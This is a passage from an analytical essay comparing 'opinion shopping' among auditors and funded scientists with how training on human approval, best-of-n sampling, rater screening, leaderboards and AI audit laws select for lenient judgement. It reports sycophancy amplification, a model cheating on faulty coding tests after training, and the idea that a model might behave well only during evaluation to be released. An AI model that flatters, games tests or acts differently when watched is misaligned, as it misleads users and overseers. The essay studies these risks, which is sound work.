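The simulation has 20 scientists and two treatments. Treatment A, leaving the arrhythmia alone, succeeds 50% of the time, and treatment B, the drug, succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, every scientist runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever treatment he thinks is better. He then updates his beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using his own results and those of the colleagues he is in contact with.

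Scientists also differ in method. One may count a suppressed arrhythmia as a success while another measures survival, so the same drug may appear to succeed 42% of the time in one laboratory and 49% in another. Holman and Bruner model this by drawing each scientist's apparent success rates from a normal distribution centred on the true rates. A wider distribution represents more diverse methods.

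From time to time a scientist leaves and a new one arrives. The newcomer starts with random beliefs but learns a method from an existing member of the community, and members who run more trials are more likely to be the teacher. Biologists use the same kind of process to model evolution in small populations.

The company funds any scientist whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. In the main simulations, the margin is 3 percentage points, so a scientist gets funding if his method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials per round.

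For example, suppose that the 20 scientists each run 75 trials per round and that five of them use methods that favour the drug, so those five produce a quarter of the evidence. If the company pays each of the five to run 100 more trials, they produce 875 of the 2,000 trials in each round, or 44%. The chance that one of them trains the next newcomer also rises to roughly 44%. The number of scientists with favourable methods would on average stay at five without the money, but with it the number at first grows by about one for every five scientists who leave, and the company funds the new ones too.

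Industry funding made the community significantly less likely to agree on the better treatment, and more money made the effect stronger. Without diversity of method, funding had no effect. This last result follows from the funding rule, although Holman and Bruner treat it as a finding. If every method gives the drug its true rate of 45%, nobody passes the 48% threshold.

Even without industry funding, all 20 scientists ended up using the worse treatment in many runs with moderately diverse methods. The scientists take their colleagues' figures at face value, so a few misleading methods can mislead everyone. Part of the error in the funded communities would therefore have occurred without the funding.

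Holman and Bruner then added an independent agency that funds scientists on merit, defined as running more than 75 trials per round. This made matters worse, because a scientist who runs 60 trials of his own and 20 for the company passes the threshold, while a colleague who runs 70 without help does not. When the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for, its funding improved the community's judgement. In the real case, many of the researchers with industry funding also held grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

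The simulation shows that selection could have produced the consensus on heart drugs without changing anyone's mind, but it doesn't show how much of the consensus selection actually produced. The wider evidence has the same limit. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), which applies the idea to technology companies, mentions that tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Either selection or pressure on the scientists could explain that difference.

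### A funder that has to learn

The company in this simulation knows exactly how far each scientist's method favours its drug. In real life nobody knows this, including the scientists. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that this assumption might be producing the result, so they built a model in which the funder starts out ignorant and learns by reinforcement. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots on ratings, but in this model the learner is the funder, which selects the scientists.

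One hundred scientists test a hypothesis that is true and inconvenient for the company. Each has a fixed chance of getting the right answer, and these chances average 55%. For each scientist, the funder keeps an estimate of the reward from funding him and another of the reward from not funding him. When a funded scientist gets a result that suits the company, the funder becomes more likely to fund him again. It learns nothing about scientists it doesn't fund, so it makes half of its choices at random to avoid settling too early on a few who happened to get favourable results.

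After each of 400 rounds, all the scientists count the new results for and against the hypothesis and adjust their beliefs. No scientist changes methods or leaves.

The funder could still mislead the community. When it was the only source of money and the scientists' methods were diverse enough, it often kept them from agreeing on the truth and could even lead them to agree on the false answer.

A simpler rule, under which the company renews the grant of anyone whose last study suited it, shows why diversity matters so much. Suppose that half of the 100 scientists get the right answer 40% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. After one study each, the company renews 30 of the less accurate scientists and 15 of the more accurate ones. Half of the next set of studies will be right, down from 55%. If the two groups are right 20% and 90% of the time, the average is still 55% at first,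 but the company renews 40 and 5, and only 28% of the next studies will be right. In general, if the average chance of a right answer is m and its variance across scientists is v, the chance among those the company renews is

m − v / (1 − m).

The formula has no term for what the company knew in advance. The company found the less accurate scientists just by reacting to results. With no variance among the scientists, the renewed ones would be as accurate as the rest.

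Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random partly counteracted the bias. The company then needed a more diverse community to have the same effect, but some runs still never reached full agreement on the truth. The simpler rule again suggests why. If half of all studies come from randomly chosen scientists, the share of right answers rises from 50% to 52.5% in the first example, which is enough for the community to settle on the truth, but only from 28% to about 41% in the second, which is not enough.

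The model's learning rate, which controls how much a new result changes the funder's estimate of a scientist, is unusually high. It is set to 1.05, while learning rates are usually between 0 and 1. At 1.05, the funder practically discards its earlier estimate whenever a new result comes in. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto say that the learning rate seemed to affect only how long the model took to settle, and that the model's settings need more testing. The main result probably doesn't depend on the learning rate, since the simpler rule, which uses only the last study, also produces the bias.

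### How much intent is left?

Holman and Bruner's scientists want only the truth, so the bias does not come from their intentions. The company's funding rule, however, selects methods that make its drug look good. If a real company followed that rule to get favourable results, it would intend those results by the counterfactual test, since it would have no reason to pick those scientists if favourable results were certain anyway. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto worry that industrial selection moves moral responsibility from the scientists to the company.

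The history is less clear than the model because Morganroth's method was more favourable to the drugs than Lown's, but also much quicker and cheaper. A company that cared only about cost would have funded the same people. The cancelled contracts suggest that companies cared about results, although Winkle's more rigorous studies presumably also cost more.

For the bias itself, the reason doesn't matter. Let x be how lenient each overseer is and w how much influence the selection process gives him. The average leniency after selection, weighted by influence, differs from the average before it by

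Cov(w, x) / E[w],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when lenient overseers tend to get more influence, and E[w] is the average influence. If cheap methods happen to be lenient, a company that selects for cheapness selects for leniency too.

The learning funder lacks the company's foreknowledge but shares its preference, because it still earns a reward when a study suits the company. If it earned the same reward whatever the study found, it would have no reason to favour one scientist over another and the bias would disappear. So by the counterfactual test it intends the favourable studies, at least in the thin sense that a table of numbers can have intentions.

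The funder does not intend to mislead the scientific community, however, because its reward depends on the results of the studies it funds and not on what other scientists come to believe. If the false consensus were guaranteed anyway, the funder would still choose the same scientists. The consensus is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car in the garage fire.

Holman and Bruner's merit agency comes closer to selection without any relevant intent. It has no preference between the treatments and aims only to support productive scientists. It still strengthens the bias, but only because the company has already made the scientists with favourable methods more productive. In the runs without company money, productivity is unrelated to method, so the selection of teachers favours neither treatment on average. An interested party is not logically necessary for selection to create bias,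 but it explains why selection would keep favouring the same treatment.

### What selection needs

All these models require overseers whose judgements differ. If rating agencies agree about a simple bond, the issuer gains nothing by choosing between them, and if scientists all use the same method, the company has nobody to favour. The need for differing judgements is awkward for philosophers of science who recommend diversity as a protection against bias. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto still think diversity is good for science, but argue that commercial interests can exploit it.

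However, selection favours leniency only if the differences affect who gets chosen. A company that can't predict which auditor will be lenient gets an average auditor, and a funder that draws lots gets average scientists. Selection must retain the more lenient overseers or give them more influence, either for their leniency itself or for something that goes with it, such as a low price. Variation and this kind of retention are enough to bias a single published opinion.

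Selection can bias a whole body of overseers only if the influence of each choice also lasts. In Holman and Bruner's model, it lasts because newcomers inherit the methods of productive scientists. In the learning model, which has no newcomers, it lasts because results accumulate. A scientist begins with the equivalent of at most 2,000 earlier results, and 20,000 new results arrive over the 400 rounds if the funder backs half of the scientists in each round. Among auditors, influence could last if firms that keep winning clients grow and train more of the next generation.

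The influence also lasts only while people take the selected judgements at face value. The simulated scientists never ask who paid for a study, and the investors who overpaid for complicated assets did not ask how many ratings the bank had seen. In cardiology, the 1989 trial ended the consensus by counting deaths directly, and many of the researchers who led the trial had industry funding themselves.

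## Is training on human approval the same kind of selection?

Training on human approval selects among possible answers, as a company shopping for an opinion selects among auditors. A chatbot could answer a question in many ways, each with its own probability, and training shifts probability towards the answers that raters approve of. The answers don't change, just as a lenient auditor doesn't change his views when a new client hires him.

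### How approval changes what is common

Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation, which tracks how each type's share of a population grows or shrinks. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an established comparison between a population and a policy, in which the probability of an output corresponds to a type's share. The equation for a chatbot can be derived in a few steps.

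Take one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers. Answer i has probability pᵢ and earns reward rᵢ, and the policy's average reward is r̄ = Σ pᵢrᵢ. A simple softmax policy keeps a separate score zᵢ for each answer and gives the answer a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ). One training method, the natural policy gradient, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, and in this case it raises each score at a rate equal to the answer's reward. The quantity exp(zᵢ) then grows like a population in which every member of type i has rᵢ offspring per unit of time. The population as a whole grows at the average rate r̄, so the share of type i changes at the rate

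dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄).

This is the replicator equation. An answer becomes more common if its reward is above average and less common if it is below average, whether or not the answer is true. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it.

The match with natural policy gradient is exact when the policy stores a separate score for every output, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows. The ordinary gradient instead changes each score zᵢ at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), and the extra factor pᵢ slows the growth of rare answers. With only two answers, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the ordinary gradient changes those probabilities at 2p(1 − p) times the speed of the replicator equation. That is half the speed when the answers are equally common, but about a fiftieth when one of them has a probability of 1%.

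Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the ordinary gradient still drives out everything that earns less than the top reward, if training runs for long enough. They also prove that it favours whichever of two equally rewarded options was more common at the start. For example, suppose two equally approved answers start at 60% and 30%, and a worse one at 10%. When the worse answer has shrunk to 1%, the replicator equation puts the other two at 66% and 33%, still two to one. The ordinary gradient puts them at about 79% and 20%, so the starting model's habits matter even where raters are indifferent.

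Real training methods only partly match these idealisations. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that an idealised form of PPO, an algorithm often used to train chatbots, follows the replicator equation when its steps are very small.

### From 10% flattery to 45%

If nothing held it back, this kind of selection would end with only the top-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one, training tries to maximise

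E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires rᵢ − β log(πᵢ/π₀ᵢ) to be the same for every answer, which gives

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z,

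where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists were using it years before the developers of language models, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, that the rest are honest, and that flattery earns 0.1 more reward. On the scale that reward models commonly use, this slight preference means that raters pick the flattering answer in 52.5% of direct comparisons. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, so about 45% of answers now flatter the user.

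Flattery would have reached 23% with β = 0.1, twice the penalty used here, and 94% with β = 0.02. The replicator equation reaches the penalised optimum after 1/β units of time, which is 20 here, so the penalty works like stopping selection early.

Nothing in this process represents the rater as someone who enjoys flattery. The reward model predicts raters' judgements but passes only a number to the update rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula holds when the reward comes from an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. Flattering answers would have spread just as fast if their extra 0.1 had come from being more accurate.

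The formula also has the same form as Bayes's rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting policy as a prior belief about good answers and the reward as new evidence. Training treats the reward as reliable evidence, much as the simulated scientists treated the figures from their industry-funded colleagues.

The resemblance to those scientists extends to the mathematics. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the change in any behaviour equals its covariance with exp(r/β), divided by the average of exp(r/β). This is the formula for selection among lenient overseers, Cov(w, x)/E[w], with exp(r/β) as the influence w and flattery as the trait x. They conclude that training can amplify a bias in the rewards but cannot create one.

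The bias is common but far from universal. Shapira and colleagues had a language model reply to questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer, writing 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models then scored the replies. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers selected more strongly for reward, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Selection for approval therefore produces flattery only where the raters, or the model that predicts their ratings, already favor it.

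They also conjecture that raters are more biased when judging answers to their own questions, because people tend to like answers that repeat their own mistakes. Nobody has to intend this, and it would apply to the thumbs-up clicks OpenAI used for GPT-4o, since those came from the people who had asked the questions.

Researchers still disagree about whether training on approval makes chatbots more sycophantic overall. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement. Researchers often count the times a model changes its answer after a user states an opinion. That count depends on both how strongly the opinion influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand, and the later stages of training mostly change how firmly it holds its answer.

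### Keeping the best of n answers

Developers can also select for approval without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Picking the answer that a reward model scores highest follows the same arithmetic as shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose one answer in ten is flattering and the reward model always scores flattery above honesty. The highest-scoring of six answers will be flattering whenever at least one of the six is, which happens 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the time. A company that only one auditor in ten would pass has the same chance of getting a clean opinion from at least one of six auditors.

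That is close to the 45% in the training example, and the two methods generally give similar results. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares policies by how often their answers beat the original model's. By this measure, best-of-n does essentially as well as the best possible policy that has moved equally far from the original.

Best-of-n can only select from outputs the model can already produce, just as an opinion shopper can only select from opinions that auditors are already willing to give. In an example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the highest-scoring output has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the second-highest has a probability of 1 in 1,000. As n grows, the results barely change for long stretches, then shift when n is large enough for the next of these rare outputs to appear.

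Best-of-n usually does the user more good than auditor shopping does investors, because different answers can differ in quality. If quality and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation s, the highest-scoring of five answers will on average score 1.64s above the mean, with half of that gain coming from better quality and half from error.

Selection changes behaviour when the scorer's mistakes consistently favour a certain kind of answer. If the mistakes were random each time, the winning score would still be too high, but flattery would be no more common among the winners.

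### Who selects, and what stays the same

The mathematics matches well, but the overseer and the party under oversight have exchanged places.

| | Opinion shopping | Training on approval | Best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the selecting | The company's management | An update rule | A rule that keeps the top score |
| What it selects among | Auditors | Answers the policy could give | Answers the policy has just given |
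| What changes | The auditor | The policy | The answer the user sees |
| What can stay the same | The company and its accounts | The raters and their standards | The policy and the scorer |

A company's managers know what an auditor is and what a mild opinion would do for them, but an update rule has no such knowledge. It does respond to differences in reward. If every answer received the same reward, rᵢ − r̄ would be zero and nothing would change. So the rule aims at reward in the thin sense in which the learning funder aimed at favourable studies. It does not aim at the raters' mistakes, because a point has the same effect on the update whether or not the answer deserved it.

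There is a reasonable case that training on human approval counts as capture. Raters can end up like the honest auditors who are too lenient only with the clients that choose them. Suppose that raters overrate flattering answers and judge all others correctly. If flattering answers go from 10% of what they see at the start of training to 45% by the end, the raters' judgements as a whole come to favour the chatbot, even though no rater has changed his standards.

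However, nobody has dismissed a strict rater or promoted a lenient one. Every rater can still start marking flattery down, and if enough of them did, the same update rule would start to remove it. A company whose lenient auditor became strict would probably look for another. Training is more like a company that keeps its auditor and gradually learns which entries he fails to check. Most people would say the company had outmanoeuvred this auditor, and would call him captured only if he had stopped trying to catch it. Opinion shopping is therefore a good model of how the bias grows in training, but a poor one of what happens to the overseer.

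The comparison is closer when people do the selecting. Developers test a trained model, change the training and try again, and they decide which version to release. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this as a second round of selection, which often works against the first. For example, developers might offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour to see whether it accepts. A model motivated only by reward would accept and reveal its motive, even though training had favoured it. But a model motivated to be released could behave well during the test, and developers who can't recognise it may select for it by accident.

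### One update changes many answers

The replicator equation assumes that each answer has its own score. A language model computes all its answers with the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so rewarding one answer also changes others.

Suppose, for example, that the score for flattery on each prompt is the sum of a general tendency to flatter, which all prompts share, and an adjustment for that prompt alone. Developers train on 100 similar prompts. Each prompt changes its own adjustment once, but all 100 change the shared tendency, which therefore moves 100 times as far. If training raises flattery from 10% to 45% on these prompts, it also raises it to almost 45% on a prompt that no rater has seen.

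This is why general strategies have an advantage. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this advantage to how language models learn broad patterns, which help with many passages of text, more than they memorise particular passages. "Agree with the user" and "work out what the grader wants" are both general strategies in this sense.

Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small language model. They first taught it to answer either as "Alice", who answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or as "Bob", who did the reverse. After this stage the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions, with no reward for using either name.

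The model became Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, though the questions differed only in their label. With a model 27 times larger, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on A and again fell to zero on B. The reward had strengthened a whole pattern of behaviour, including a part that earned nothing in training. The researchers had built both patterns into the models beforehand, so the experiment shows that training can select between strategies, but not how often ordinary models contain such clearly separated strategies.

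An auditor's leniency reaches only the companies that hire him. A strategy that training has strengthened can reach every conversation the chatbot has.

### The reasoning behind an answer

Training also changes the computation that produced an answer. Reward strengthens a model's habit of flattering raters if the flattery came from habit, and it can strengthen planning if the model flattered a rater because it had worked out that he would like it.

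A company that hires an auditor for his mild opinion also gets the disposition that produced it, whether honest optimism or a willingness to please. The auditor is the overseer, whereas training on human approval selects dispositions in the system being overseen. It can therefore strengthen an intention to mislead the rater if the system already has the beginnings of one.

Azarbal and colleagues found that reasoning can spread even when every rewarded outcome is good. They gave a model programming problems, some with a faulty test, and a prompt that encouraged it to cheat by writing code just to pass the tests. They threw away every solution that cheated, removed the encouragement from the prompt and trained models to imitate the rest. GPT-4o cheated more often after this training.

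The reasoning attached to the honest solutions is a likely explanation. In the discussion of *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the researchers report that half of these passages mentioned a test and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Selecting honest solutions had removed the cheating but kept much of the thinking that goes with it. However, two newer models that already cheated a great deal cheated less after the same training, though still more than after standard training.

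One commenter warns against reading too much into this, because the experiment strengthened reasoning that the model had written down, and the computation that caused an answer may be different. An update will favour whichever change most easily makes the same words more likely, and that change may not strengthen the computation that originally produced them. Reward probably tends to strengthen the thinking behind an answer, but it doesn't have to.

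### Does training on reward create a wish for reward?

The strongest case that a system selected for approval need not want approval is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner, an AI safety researcher, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. To qualify, an agent that likes pizza would have to prefer the reward for eating pizza to the pizza itself.

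Turner argues that we usually have no reason to expect training to produce such a preference. If a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations the robot is using at the time, which process information about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training hasn't strengthened a tendency to choose actions because they lead to the button being pressed. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so could make it care about buttons instead.

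On this view, the argument from selection would also lead to false conclusions. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people don't try to have as many children as possible. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. For example, if a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward.

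Turner also rejects appeals to theorems that reinforcement learning eventually finds the highest-reward policy, because these theorems generally require the learner to try everything often enough. A person who has never taken cocaine doesn't become addicted to it just because it would be rewarding. Similarly, an AI system that never tries to seize its reward button won't learn to do so from a reward it never received.

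This is a good argument against treating every flattering chatbot as a reward-seeker, because approval in training is not enough to establish a wish for approval. But the argument is weaker for language models than for the robot. Before anyone rewards them, they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including accounts of tests, raters and AI training, so they may start with thoughts about reward that the robot lacked. Turner conceded this in 2025, and added that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts. The comparison with evolution is also weaker for language models, since our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to pursue.

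The range of training tasks also matters. A model that faces only a few kinds of grader can do well with a separate habit for each. If it faces many, reasoning about what the grader will reward can help with all of them, including new ones, and training strengthens that reasoning each time it helps. Turner's essay allows for this possibility, and a toy model discussed later makes the conditions more precise. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cautions that developers rarely train models to the highest possible reward, so motives that lead to somewhat less reward can survive.

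Turner's argument is about methods that adjust a policy directly after each reward, and does not automatically extend to systems that search for high reward while running. In best-of-n sampling, a simple example, the policy may write its answers without regard to the score, but the system chooses among them only by score. If all the answers were guaranteed the same score, the system would have no basis for choosing one over another. By the counterfactual test, the combined system aims at a high score even if the language model inside it does not.

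## Where are the evaluators of AI systems themselves selected?

The company that runs the training can dismiss a strict rater, while the update rule can't. Developers decide who rates the answers, which reward model stands in for the raters, and which tests to run on the finished model. They revisit these decisions often, each time keeping some evaluators and dropping others.

### Raters who agree with the majority

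To catch raters who click without reading, developers commonly give many raters the same comparisons and drop anyone who often disagrees with the majority. This can leave a group that is more lenient towards flattery, even if nobody was thinking about flattery.

Suppose that 60% of raters like flattery and choose a flattering answer over an honest one 80% of the time, while the other 40% choose it 20% of the time. Flattering answers then win 56% of the votes. To pass the check, a rater has to match the majority on at least 75 of 100 comparisons. Twenty of these are between a flattering answer and an honest one, and in a large panel the majority will choose the flattering answer on all 20. On the other 80, every rater has an 80% chance of matching the majority. Raters who like flattery will match on 80 comparisons on average, and raters who dislike it on 68. About 91% of those who like it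 pass, compared with about 5% of those who dislike it. Among the raters who remain, flattering answers win 78% of the votes.

The check still screens out raters who click at random, since they match about 50 times and have almost no chance of passing. By the counterfactual test, the developer doesn't intend the leniency, because it would run the same check even if the raters' taste for flattery were certain to stay the same.

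The effect depends heavily on which comparisons the check includes. If only 2 of the 100 involve flattery, the share of raters who like flattery rises only from 60% to 61%. If the developer compares raters with an answer key written by experts, and the key favours honesty in all 20 cases, flattering answers win only 25% of the votes after screening. Whoever sets the standard raters are checked against therefore has more influence than any single rater.

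Raters who know they are checked for agreement may also start voting as they expect others to vote. This accommodation could make ratings more lenient even if the developer never dropped anyone. The developer would see high agreement whether it had dropped raters who disagreed or the raters had accommodated.

### Choosing a grader

A developer can train several reward models and keep the one that best predicts raters' votes on comparisons held back from training. Suppose two reward models are identical except that the first always prefers flattering answers and the second always rejects them. If flattering answers win 56% of the raters' votes, the first model is right 56% of the time and the second 44%, so the developer keeps the first. The model that replaces the raters then always prefers flattery, even though the raters were almost evenly split. This example exaggerates the danger, because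 real reward models give graded scores and can represent a slight preference as a small difference in score.

A developer usually has good reason to want a strict reward model, because a lenient one leads to a worse product, at least where customers can tell the difference. Its motives change when outsiders will read the scores. Developers often report results from automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. A developer that tries five judges and reports only the highest score is shopping for an opinion, even if all five judges are unbiased.

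The developer can cheaply run all five judges and compare their scores before choosing one, which gives it an advantage over a company shopping for an auditor. It therefore gets the full bias in the earlier model of honest auditors, because it doesn't have to guess which judge will score it highest. But if the developer publishes the answers, outsiders can run other judges on them, which is easier than auditing a company's accounts again.

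### Repairing a test where models fail

Researchers retire a test when the best models get nearly everything right, because it no longer distinguishes between them. This usually makes evaluation stricter, since a harder test replaces it. Dropping a test on which models do badly looks more like opinion shopping, but it can be the right decision if the test is faulty. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 reported many faulty tasks. There is no reason to keep a task that rejects correct programs, just as there is no reason to keep an auditor who gives going-concern opinions to healthy companies.

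People tend to look for faulty test tasks among the ones a model failed. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model can solve 70% of them. Ten faulty tasks reject every answer, and another ten faulty tasks accept every answer. The model solves 56 of the 80 sound tasks and gets credit for the ten that accept anything, so it scores 66%. Reviewers who examine only its failures will find and remove the ten tasks that reject everything, which raises the score to 66 out of 90, or 73%. If they had also examined its successes, they would have removed all 20 faulty tasks and gotten the correct score of 70%.

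Every removal in this example was justified, and the reviewers made no mistakes about the tasks they examined. The revised test is lenient only because of how they chose which tasks to examine.

### The leaderboard that kept its voters

A developer can also leave the evaluator alone and choose which model to submit. Chatbot Arena, a public website created in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site allowed a few developers to test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the variant they preferred. It counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models.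 Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for models that handle images was included.

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, as is the rating from the most lenient of several honest auditors. The paper reports the size of this effect in its simulations inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Its experiment on the live site is easier to interpret. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

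Chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between identical copies, since each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that margin is the usual 95% interval, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be a little over 20 points too high on average. The 38-point gap between the different versions may partly reflect a real difference in quality, in which case a developer that released the higher-scoring version would also give users a better model.

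Testing several models privately and publishing only the best score is best-of-n sampling with whole models instead of answers. The voters and the scoring formula stay the same, so the developer has not replaced its evaluator. It may not even want an inflated score, because a developer that only wanted to learn which version people prefer would run the same private tests. That motive does not explain as easily why the developer keeps the other scores secret.

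The site's operators did affect the evaluation in other ways. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the votes, while no model from the smaller company Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. The operators had also almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though they officially listed only 47 as retired. Developers whose models appear more often collect more visitors' prompts, which are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

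"The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests that some of these problems may have emerged gradually, as the leaderboard's operators made design choices and concessions to large developers. If so, the operators were accommodating developers, and nobody needed to plan the result. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which develops models and has submitted some to the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. The operators responded that one developer's choice to submit more models does not make the site unfair to another. Even if they are right about fairness between developers, a reader who sees only the best of 27 scores is like an investor who sees only the highest of several credit ratings.

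### Who hires an AI developer's auditor?

An AI developer's outside auditor is the closest parallel to a financial auditor. Illinois was the first American state to require such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). From 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must be audited each year for compliance with the law's safety and disclosure rules.

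California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, instead regulates the auditors, who will have to join a state register by 2029 before they can sell audits of compliance with state law. Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, including outside evaluation.

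| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Rule on dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, every year | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the findings | None |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified, but the auditor must be on the register | Not specified, but the auditor may accept reasonable pay | None |
| White House accord | Not specified, which in practice leaves it to the company | Not specified | None |

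The Illinois entries come from the engrossed text that the General Assembly published before the governor signed the bill. That text also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports the same bar in the signed act, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the same rule on fees.

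These rules target bribery and conflicts of interest. They don't stop a developer from choosing an honest auditor who is likely to be lenient. An explicit promise to renew the contract in return for a good report would arguably break the rule on fees, which covers payment for the audit. But a developer that gets a harsh report can still hire someone else the following year.

The developer may also be able to act sooner, by dismissing the auditor after seeing bad findings in a draft. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, so if the dismissal comes before the final report arrives, the developer may have nothing to publish. Publicly traded American companies must promptly announce a change of financial auditor, but the audit section of the Illinois bill has no such requirement.

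How much a developer could gain by shopping for an auditor depends on how much honest auditors disagree. Auditors will have to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and assess its internal controls in detail, with no earlier audits under this law to guide them. Companies already shop successfully for opinions on their internal financial controls, where auditors have much more experience.

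California's rules on independence are more detailed. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in the subject being audited. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bans this only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could accept a job soon after signing a favourable report.

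The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, so it also has a part in the selection. But a sincere, unusually lenient auditor breaks no rule. The register wouldn't help the public spot one either, because auditors have to list the laws they work under and the standards they apply, but not their clients or how often those clients pass. The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

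A companion law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as approved on 9 September 2026. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes these organisations as auditors whom a state agency designates for their expertise. Designation could exclude incompetent auditors, but if developers can choose freely from the state's list, they can still choose its most lenient auditor.

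Under the White House accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator and to set up an independent board committee. The committee will oversee the auditors and receive their reports. It resembles a company's audit committee, but the accord doesn't explicitly let it appoint the auditor, a power American audit committees have had since 2002.

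Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet to set standards, so they will influence both who evaluates them and what counts as passing. They know their systems best and may write good standards. But a standard can also be lenient because it reflects what the companies find reasonable, much as the regulators Kwak describes came to share the banks' outlook.

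The federal arrangements could soon change. According to Crowell & Moring's account of 26 October 2026, a new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October.

Some developers have also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their organisations. An embedded evaluator may see much more than an annual auditor does. But a developer that offers access voluntarily can normally choose whom to admit and whether to invite them back, unless it formally gives up those powers.

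A company can also avoid an unwelcome auditor by keeping audits from becoming mandatory. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but the NYU centre reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. If companies lobbied against the requirement to escape audits, they intended the result. This would be ordinary political influence, with no selection among honest auditors.

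### No evidence of shopping yet

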